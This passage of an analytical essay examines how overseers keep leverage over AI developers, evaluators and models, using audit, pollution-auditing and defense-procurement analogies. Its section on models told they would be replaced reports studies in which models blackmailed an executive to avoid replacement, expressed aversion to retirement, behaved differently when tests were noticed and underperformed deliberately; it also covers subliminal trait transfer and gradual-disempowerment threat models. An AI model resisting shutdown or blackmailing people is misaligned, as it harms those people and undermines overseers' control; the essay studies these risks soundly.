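### Less access than promised

A developer can weaken an assessment without expelling the evaluator, by shortening the visit or leaving out the systems that matter most. In September Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the November pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted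 that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this.

Apollo Research's part of the pilot concerns whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, and whether anyone would notice. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the work, which might prevent a definite answer to either question. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons, such as security, but a developer avoids an unfavourable conclusion when its evaluator can't reach one.

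Apollo Research could say this publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". METR has a similar right to disclose redactions. Neither right gives the evaluator more access, but both make it more embarrassing for a developer to restrict access, especially when people trust the evaluator.

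### Auditors that governments were afraid to lose

Accounting firms have had a similar role for much longer, and governments have had to decide how to punish them. In 2001 five firms audited nearly all large American companies. One of them, Arthur Andersen, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed that December after hiding its debts. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted Andersen for obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. A jury convicted it in June, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, stopped auditing public companies by the end of August.

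An accounting firm is more vulnerable to a conviction than the public companies that Markoff studied. Its clients need an auditor that investors trust, so they have a reason to leave once that trust is lost. American rules also barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies. Many of Andersen's clients left before the verdict, some because of Enron itself, so it is hard to separate the effect of the indictment from that of the scandal. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

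Three months later, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, one of the remaining four. The firm admitted helping wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax through fraudulent shelters. The Justice Department charged it but deferred the prosecution, much as it later did with HSBC. KPMG paid $456 million, closed part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. Prosecutors separately charged some of its former partners.

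Alberto Gonzales, then attorney general, explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even affect the national economy. Andersen's collapse had made that danger easier to imagine and also greater, because it reduced the five firms to four, and losing KPMG would have left three. But KPMG had also admitted its wrongdoing and agreed to reforms, which might have been enough for a settlement even in a market with twenty large firms.

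Official studies confirm that large companies had little choice. In *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), GAO found that the four firms audited 78% of American public companies, which made 99% of all public companies' sales. In *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), GAO reported that 82% of large companies thought they could choose from at most three firms. One reason is that auditors may not sell certain other services to companies they audit, so a company may have to rule out a firm it uses as a consultant. GAO saw no need for immediate action, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was more worried. Its *Statutory Audit Services Market Study* (2019) found that the same four firms did 97% of the audits of Britain's 350 largest listed companies, and it proposed that smaller firms share most of those audits to gain experience.

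Regulators have penalized large audit firms without ordering them to close. In 2004 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking new public audit clients for six months because it had done business with a company it was auditing. Existing clients kept their auditor, so the penalty caused the public very little disruption. Japan's regulator went further in 2006 and suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, for two months over a fraud at a cosmetics company. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left after the suspension. The firm closed the following year. Even a short suspension can destroy a firm that depends on its clients' trust, so a regulator that wants to keep an evaluator should probably start with a milder penalty.

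### The Gujarat experiment

A regulator can also change an evaluator's incentives without excluding it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best evidence, from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, much as a developer invites an evaluator. The regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors and close plants that broke the limits. But auditors competed for business from plants that did not want accurate reports.

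The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, while the rest kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements. Economists call these visits back-checks.
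- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest people.

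Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator had not raised its penalties, but accurate information made it easier for plants to believe it would impose them. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random throughout the state.

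Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't establish how much each contributed. This matters for AI because a regulator with a single trusted evaluator can adopt only some of them. It can't assign evaluators at random, but it could pay the evaluator from a central fund, have other experts repeat some of the tests, and base part of the evaluator's fee on how closely the results match. These measures don't require the regulator to threaten disqualification.

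Back-checks would be harder to apply to AI than to pollution, where a technician can measure smoke from the same chimney a week later and the law defines the limit. Two good evaluators might disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, even if neither was careless. An overseer could more easily check narrower claims, such as what share of a company's AI agents its monitors cover. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove, which would give a second team something definite to check.

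Gujarat's law also required the plants to let auditors in. Random assignment would accomplish little if a developer could refuse the evaluator the regulator sent.

### Licensing and assigning evaluators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market of licensed evaluators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private evaluators to supervise companies. Each company would have to hire one, and the government could withdraw the licence of an evaluator that did poor work. That threat is credible only if other evaluators can take over its clients. In a stronger version, the regulator would assign the evaluators and collect the fees, as in Gujarat.

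The first objection is that few people have the skills. METR has six staff inside Anthropic and Apollo has six inside OpenAI, so a rule requiring three fully staffed evaluators for every developer might spread the same people more thinly. Assignment could also waste what evaluators have learned about a company's systems, which take time to understand. A regulator could rotate evaluators every few years rather than for every review, though long postings let social ties develop.

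Developers also worry about theft, because each new evaluator adds people and computers from which an attacker could steal a model or a research method. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models in March and had tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the risk by having evaluators work on site, in Anthropic's case on company equipment. Working on site also makes evaluators easier to cut off, because the developer controls the building and the computers.

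More evaluators could also mean worse evaluations if developers shop for lenient ones. Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay to judge their bonds, offer some evidence. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Assigning evaluators to developers would remove the reason to shop. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the regulator never adopted the plan.

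The main AI bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside evaluations and license the evaluators. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the findings.

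The draft has no licences or standards for evaluators, and they could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set such standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. This is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. The ban on paying for a particular result would not fix it, because a plant there could hire a different auditor the following year. Clark, who co-wrote the licensing proposal, is now a co-founder of Anthropic.

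Registering evaluators without licensing them would make it easier for new ones to start work, which would help ease the skill shortage. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

The draft would also limit how a regulator could act on an evaluator's warning. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the evaluator. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A developer whose customers could not manage without its model would have a better defence in court,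 even if the evaluator's warning was correct.

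## Whether AI systems themselves gain leverage

In the disputes described so far, a company or an evaluator held the leverage. The Pentagon depended on Claude, but Anthropic did the negotiating, and it could have retired that version of Claude a year later whatever the outcome. A developer can be hard to replace even if it regularly retires its own models. A model gains protection of its own only when its developer, which is also its overseer, finds that model hard to withdraw.

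The protection a system gets from being hard to replace may be passive, like the leverage of a supplier that never makes a demand. Strategic leverage would require the system to pursue aims of its own, such as staying in service, and to be able to withhold its work to achieve them.

### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored the old model only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers needed more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

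These users were defending GPT-4o even though OpenAI considered GPT-5 more capable. Some had grown attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as complacent and people-pleasing. OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. Users were therefore defending the model partly for a trait that OpenAI had reason to correct.

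OpenAI tried again on January 29, 2026, announcing that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them began building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Programmers could still use the model through OpenAI's API.

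Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its removal by six months. In that time OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it thought made the change easier, and most users switched to newer models. The case is weak evidence about safety penalties, because OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o in August because of a dangerous fault, and it might not have reversed the decision if it had. But OpenAI did keep the model available because users were attached to it, and this did not require the model to have aims of its own.

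### Developers that depend on their own models

AI developers are also among the heaviest users of their models. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), AI also wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes, and the laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

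These figures measure how much the developers use AI, not how much they would lose without it. Eight times the code is surely not eight times the progress. If it were, Anthropic would lose seven-eighths of its output by switching Claude off. Google's report suggests a much smaller loss for DeepMind, but DeepMind might still slow down badly if it took AI away from engineers who had organised their work around it. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Outsiders can't easily estimate Anthropic's loss more precisely, because the company redacted much of METR's evidence on this question.

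The 88% figure is also relevant to how long a transition would take. Engineers who steer a change presumably understand it well enough to carry on without AI, though more slowly. The concern is the other 12%, and whether that share grows. One Anthropic engineer had not written a line of code for five months, and a company full of such engineers would need time to get back into practice.

A developer that suspects its own model is faulty therefore faces the same trade-off as any other overseer. Suppose its research goes twice as fast with its newest model as without AI, and 1.8 times as fast with the previous one. If the developer switched off the newest model for a month, it would lose a tenth of a month's progress if it trusted the previous model enough to use it, but half a month's if it had to stop using AI. Its competitors would keep working, so its managers would have a reason to dismiss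 the suspicion as too weak to act on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can fully build their own successors. Suspending a model would also set research back most at that stage, because the model would be doing nearly all the work.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think humanity could permanently lose control of its future just because AI replaces people in one role after another, even if no AI system seizes power.

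They assume that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want. They accept that these systems often fail people, but their argument requires only the weaker claim that most people would be worse off if the systems stopped responding to them.

They then distinguish two reasons why the systems respond. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national income for more than a century. This dependence is close to Emerson's definition of power, with the population as the supplier that governments and companies can't replace.

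The argument continues that if AI takes over the work, people lose that power, and their deliberate influence weakens with it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and can ignore their citizens. The argument depends heavily on this step, and the evidence from oil is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also keep a great deal of political influence after they stop working.

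However, these examples don't fully answer the argument. Oil states still need human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but AI could replace those workers too. Pensioners live in countries that depend on other citizens' work. No government has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so there is no historical example of how one would behave.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make existing harmful incentives more powerful. A company that profits from addictive videos, for instance, could use AI to make them more addictive. Regulators and parents could use AI too, but the researchers expect societies to take time to develop defences against new kinds of manipulation.

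The next premise is that problems in one system spread to the others. Companies enriched by AI could lobby governments and shape public opinion. To make up for people's lost economic power, a government could tax those companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes, so they would lose political power.

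The conclusion is that people might lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens. In the milder version, they stay comfortable but have less and less influence. In the worse one, AI operations outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. The worse version also requires that a very rich society stop wanting to feed everyone, even though it could do so at little cost.

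In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out organised opposition, political conflict and people's ability to refuse a technology, all of which have changed the course of earlier inventions. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question of why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answered that pressure in each system weakens resistance in the others, but this only makes resistance harder and doesn't make it unlikely.

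Jedlička is probably right that the future could unfold in more ways than the paper describes. But whether resistance succeeds depends on timing, because workers have much less chance of winning a strike once their employer no longer needs them. People may also resist losing an AI system, as GPT-4o's users did when they organised to keep it. Jedlička lists attachment among the forces that could redirect events.

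Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. The 88% figure from DeepMind is an early measurement of this kind, and it suggests even a leading AI laboratory still needs its employees.

### Models told that they would be replaced

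Strategic leverage would require a model to act on aims its overseer did not give it. Researchers have looked for this behaviour by telling models they will be replaced.

The best-known study is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In the main version, the company's new direction also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Many models still attempted blackmail when told that their replacement would have the same goal. None did when the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement.

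The scenario was artificial. The researchers deliberately gave the model few ways to respond and put the compromising fact where it could hardly miss it. They also knew of no such case in real use. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) adds that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival ethically and behaved badly when the test offered no ethical options. However, Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 7% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting, although the runs may have differed in other ways too.

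Claude models released after Opus 4 have done better. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's September 2025 safety report on the model, reported misbehavior rates near zero on tests of this kind. But the model often said it was being tested, and it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing tests. Fiora Starlight reported in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (November 2026) that older Claude models expressed strong aversion to being retired and that newer ones expressed much less. What a model writes about retirement is weak evidence of how it would act, and a developer can train a model to write about it calmly.

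The blackmail tests provide little evidence about leverage from being hard to replace. The fictional company had a replacement ready, and the model's only leverage over the executive was its knowledge of a secret. A test of strategic leverage would need to use a model that the company could not do without, and measure whether the model made its work conditional on being kept in use.

A model that is hard to replace would have less leverage than the only employee who can maintain a machine, because the employee can resign and work elsewhere, while the developer has the model's parameters and can retrain it or go back to an earlier version. But every copy of a model is likely to respond to the same situation in much the same way, so the developer probably could not get around a refusal by starting another copy. Human strikers need a union to stop their employer from replacing them with other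 workers.

A model that secretly did bad work could cause serious harm, but it would not gain leverage, because an overseer can't give in to a demand it doesn't know about. Developers have begun to look for this behavior, and Google's Gemini 4 report discusses deliberate underperformance in its section on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. No published test has shown a model bargaining successfully with its developer over its own replacement. METR's best guess in October was that current models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe of their own accord.

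### Making retirement easier to accept

Developers can try to reduce a model's reasons for resisting replacement. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it had released, and of those it used heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. It made these promises partly for safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when faced with replacement.

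The prospect of retirement doesn't deter bad behaviour, because developers retire well-behaved models too. If a model acts as though it had something to lose, the prospect only gives it a reason to resist. Anthropic therefore loses no deterrent when it makes retirement less final by keeping a model's parameters. Keeping them also lets the company bring a model back if retiring it was a mistake.

Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company kept it available to paying users and, on request, to programmers. In its interview, the model asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, which staff review but don't edit. In an earlier pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was largely neutral about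 its retirement and asked for more help for users who would miss it.

Anthropic did not promise the same for other models, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers loved it. Popularity helped Opus 3, as it had helped GPT-4o, and a disliked model with the same preferences might only have been stored.

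In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the policy for going further than anything at other laboratories, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. Fiora Starlight, writing for the research group Anima Labs, objects strongly to how laboratories retire models. Starlight suspects that newer models seem calmer because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers, in ways that damage them. Anthropic's simpler explanation would be that it has been training models to view such situations more positively. It is uncertain whether models have experiences that matter morally, but the safety argument holds even if they have none.

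Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published on September 14, 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

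The rule is compatible with Anthropic's approach, since a developer can forbid a model to resist and also give it less reason to. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how reliably its models would obey the rule. Even perfect obedience would remove only strategic leverage. If a hospital booked every bed through one AI scheduler, the scheduler would be just as hard to switch off even if it never resisted shutdown.

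### Why a second model may have the same fault

An overseer that distrusts one model may turn to another, but the second may have the same fault because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public collections of models' answers, one kept by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, called Helm, by Stanford University.

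| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | About 5 points | About 13.5 points |

When both were wrong, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although nobody had publicly reported a link between them. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found, using another measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

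Part of this pattern may come from known errors in the answer key of the test behind both collections. When good models all correctly answer a question with a wrong answer key, they count as sharing a mistake. But accurate models also deviated from human judgement in similar ways when 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions. People's ratings are subjective, but they don't depend on that answer key.

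Kim and colleagues used the CV ratings to simulate 20 employers, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates, but an employer switching from one model to another would do little to help those the models had misjudged.

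Before switching models, an overseer might ask one model to check another's answers. In the same study, models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The judges often overrated models from their own company even more.

Faults can also pass directly from one model to its successor. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained models on data written by another model, such as lists of numbers that seemed unrelated to its traits. The new models picked up those traits anyway, but generally only if both models were built from the same starting model. A developer that suspects its current model is faulty should therefore be wary of a replacement which that model helped to train. Kavukcuoglu's account of AI helping to build its successors suggests that such replacements are becoming common.

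These results don't directly show how many of the old model's wrongful rejections a new one would repeat, which is what the benefits department in the earlier example needs to know. A claim has only two outcomes, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. In the version with a phase-out, the department lost 37 by dropping the supplier and gained about 47, of which about 32 came from ending the wrongful rejections and 15 from deterring its other suppliers. If the new model repeated 60% of the wrongful rejections, an invented figure, the 32 would shrink to about 13 and the total gain to about 28. That is less than the 37 lost, so the department would do better to keep the model it distrusts. It could look for a replacement with different faults, but the most accurate models, which it would otherwise prefer, tend to be the most alike.

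## Whether fallback options restore the threat

The benefits department could not credibly threaten to drop its supplier, mainly because doing so would have left it without a working system for seven months. It could shorten that gap by preparing a replacement before any dispute began.

### What a standby changes

Suppose the department keeps a second company's model ready. Its staff have connected the model to the claims software, approved its security and tested it on past claims. The one-off switching cost, S, falls from 20 to 5 because most of the work is already done, and the transition, T, shortens from seven months to one. The standby is still slightly worse than the main model, so q stays at 1. Ending the contract would now cost 5 + 10 + 23 = 38 instead of 107. The department would gain 60, so its threat becomes credible.

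The shorter transition matters most. The cost would be 53 if only T had fallen, which is already low enough, but 92 if only S had fallen. The standby also has to be reasonably good. If q were 2 instead of 1, the cost would be 61 and the threat would again fail, though narrowly.

Keeping the standby ready might cost 1 a month, or 24 over two years. By the time of a dispute, the department has committed this money and can't recover it by backing down, so it isn't a cost of carrying out the threat. Adding it to the 38 would give 62 and wrongly suggest that the department was bluffing.

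The standby's cost of 24 does matter when the department decides whether to buy it. If the developer breaks the rules and then gives in, the department gains 60 from having the standby, so it is worth buying only if the chance of such a violation is above 40%. If the chance is 10%, the department spends 24 to gain 6 on average. The purchase is an even worse deal if the developer is stubborn, because the department then has to switch and gains only 22.

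However, these are the chances of a violation without a standby. A visible standby may keep the developer from breaking the rules, and after two years without a violation, an accountant could easily conclude that the department had wasted its money. The standby would also be useful if the main model broke down or its developer went bankrupt. Ten departments could share one and pay 2.4 each, which would be worthwhile if the chance of a violation were above 4%. But if all ten rented the main model from the same developer, they might all need the standby at the same time.

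### The competition between two engine makers

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only maker of the F100, the engine in the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engine was powerful, but it sometimes stalled in flight and its parts wore out quickly. As Drewes (1987) recounts in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, Air Force officers thought the company cared more about profits than about fixing these problems. The Air Force began paying General Electric to develop another engine. It wanted to make Pratt more responsive and to have a proven standby, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* (2025).

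The prospect of competition changed Pratt's behaviour before the Air Force had ordered any of the new engines. In December 1982 Pratt offered to supply almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price, with warranties of a kind it had refused to give a few years earlier. The threat appears to have worked without being carried out, but Pratt also needed the Air Force's business more than before because its commercial sales had been disappointing.

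The Air Force turned down the offer and asked both companies to bid for the whole order and for various shares of it. Pratt made a good bid for the whole order but a deliberately poor one for anything less, apparently to pressure the Air Force into keeping a single supplier. In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from General Electric, 75% of the first year's order, and the other 40 from Pratt. It had already bought another 120 from Pratt that year to avoid delaying aircraft production, so even with a competitor ready, it could not stop buying from Pratt immediately. Pratt then improved its offers, and by 1990 General Electric's share had fallen to 36%.

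Estimates of the savings vary. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reports that the Air Force paid nearly 30% less for engines in the first four years than it had originally budgeted, and about 21% less over the engines' whole life. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) puts the savings in this and one other engine competition at 11% to 18% of the purchase price. It compares actual prices with what a single supplier would probably have charged, which is a better test than comparing them with the original budget, but it leaves out the extra cost of running two production lines. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that splitting the order cost more than giving it all to either company, though it accepted the Air Force's reasons for splitting it.

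An overseer cares more about a supplier's conduct than about its prices. Woolsey and colleagues report general agreement that the engine makers became more responsive. The new contracts support this, since they included warranties and gave the Air Force the design data it needed to buy spare parts elsewhere. The Pentagon often lacked such data when it dealt with TransDigm. The evidence that competition improved quality is weaker, because the competing engines were more reliable than the original F100 but no more reliable than engines of the same period that faced no competition.

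*The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) also attributes the Air Force programme's success partly to low technical risk, since both companies were modifying existing engines. When an AI model has no equal, its overseer has no comparable existing model to adapt as a fallback.

### When a second supplier costs more

The Pentagon later considered buying two kinds of engine for its F-35 fighter, again from Pratt and a General Electric team. Congress ordered three studies of how much competition would have to save to pay for the second engine. Their estimates were about 12%, 25% and 40%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009).

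GAO gave the lowest figure. It put the extra cost at $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion and assumed that two kinds of engine would cost no more to maintain than one. Woolsey and colleagues gave the highest figure, 40%. They put the extra cost at $8.8 billion, about half of it for operating and supporting the second engine. Their figure would fall to 18% if the companies also competed for support work. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011), the Pentagon decided that competition was unlikely to save enough and ended the programme in 2011.

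Developing a second engine costs billions, but a government that wants a second AI model can rent one that a competitor has already built. It would still need two sets of software connections, tests, security approvals and trained staff. Their costs resemble the support costs that GAO left out, and a department could easily overlook them too.

A second supplier can also charge too much. In *Competition in Defense Acquisition*, Boger, Greer and Liao (1989) examined seven weapons that the Pentagon had bought from two suppliers and compared the results with how busy the aerospace industry was at the time.

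| Weapon | Effect of the second supplier on cost | Share of industry capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| TOW missile | 26.0% saved | 63.5% |
| Rockeye bomb | 25.5% saved | 70.9% |
| Bullpup missile | 18.7% saved | 76.2% |
| Sparrow missile | 25.0% lost | 81.6% |
| Sidewinder missile | 71.3% lost | 82.3% |
| Shillelagh missile | 4.7% lost | 87.0% |
| MK-46 torpedo | 30.9% lost | 91.6% |

Companies with idle factories bid low, while busy ones had little reason to. The Pentagon also guaranteed the losing bidder enough work to stay in business, so a company could bid high for that share without risk. Seven cases is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible, and it could apply to AI. A developer without enough computers for its existing customers has little reason to offer a government good terms for serving as a backup.

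Other studies disagree about whether dual sourcing saves money on missiles. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found losses in all four programmes it examined. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that a second supplier cut costs significantly after correcting for how the Pentagon chose which missiles got one. The Pentagon was more likely to add a supplier after the first had quality problems. Those missiles may have been heading for higher costs anyway, so simple comparisons could understate the savings from a second supplier.

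### Why a supplier might want a competitor

Economic theory is also divided. *Second Sourcing* (Riordan and Sappington, 1989) analyses a model in which a second producer is often of little value and can leave everyone worse off than having only one. One possible reason is that a company has less to gain from developing a good product if it must later share the sales.

Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, show why a monopolist might invite a competitor. Customers who have to spend a lot to start using a product fear that the seller will raise the price afterwards, and they have no reason to believe a promise not to. If the set-up costs are large, the seller may therefore earn more by committing in advance to let a competitor in later. An AI developer could do this by licensing another company to run its model.

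A second company selling the same model would protect a customer from a price rise but not from a fault in the model. The US Navy had a similar arrangement in the 1980s, when Pratt & Whitney built a fighter engine to General Electric's design. Officials told GAO that the companies became somewhat more responsive, but that this was poor competition because neither was offering a better design.

In theory, a replacement can also lower what a buyer pays even if it costs more than the original. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, consider a government that doesn't know its supplier's real costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that these are equally likely to be 60 or 90, and that an alternative system would cost 100. If the government pays whatever the supplier says it needs, the supplier will always say 90. But if the contract commits the government to buy the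 alternative whenever the supplier asks for 90, a supplier whose real cost is 60 has to admit it to keep the work. The government then pays 60 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 80 rather than 90.

The government has to make this commitment before it learns the answer, because afterwards it would rather pay an honest supplier 90 than buy the alternative for 100. An overseer could similarly write into its first contract that certain violations will move the work to a standby, even if the standby is worse.

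### What current rules require

The main American rule on dependence on AI suppliers is OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB, the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to look for signs of lock-in when they test products and to write licences that avoid it. Agencies must also make sure that the parts needed to run and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary. According to JD Supra, OMB recommends asking bidders about transferring knowledge, data and models to another supplier.

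The memo covers contracts that agencies put out to bid or extended from about the end of September 2025. Some of the civilian agencies that dropped Claude within days the following February probably had older contracts, so it is hard to know whether the memo helped them. It exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems, so it did not cover Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, where the dependence was greatest. A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds contract terms for language models, but they concern political bias and accuracy, not lock-in. In April 2026 White House officials were drafting a memo that would urge national security agencies to use several AI providers, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026).

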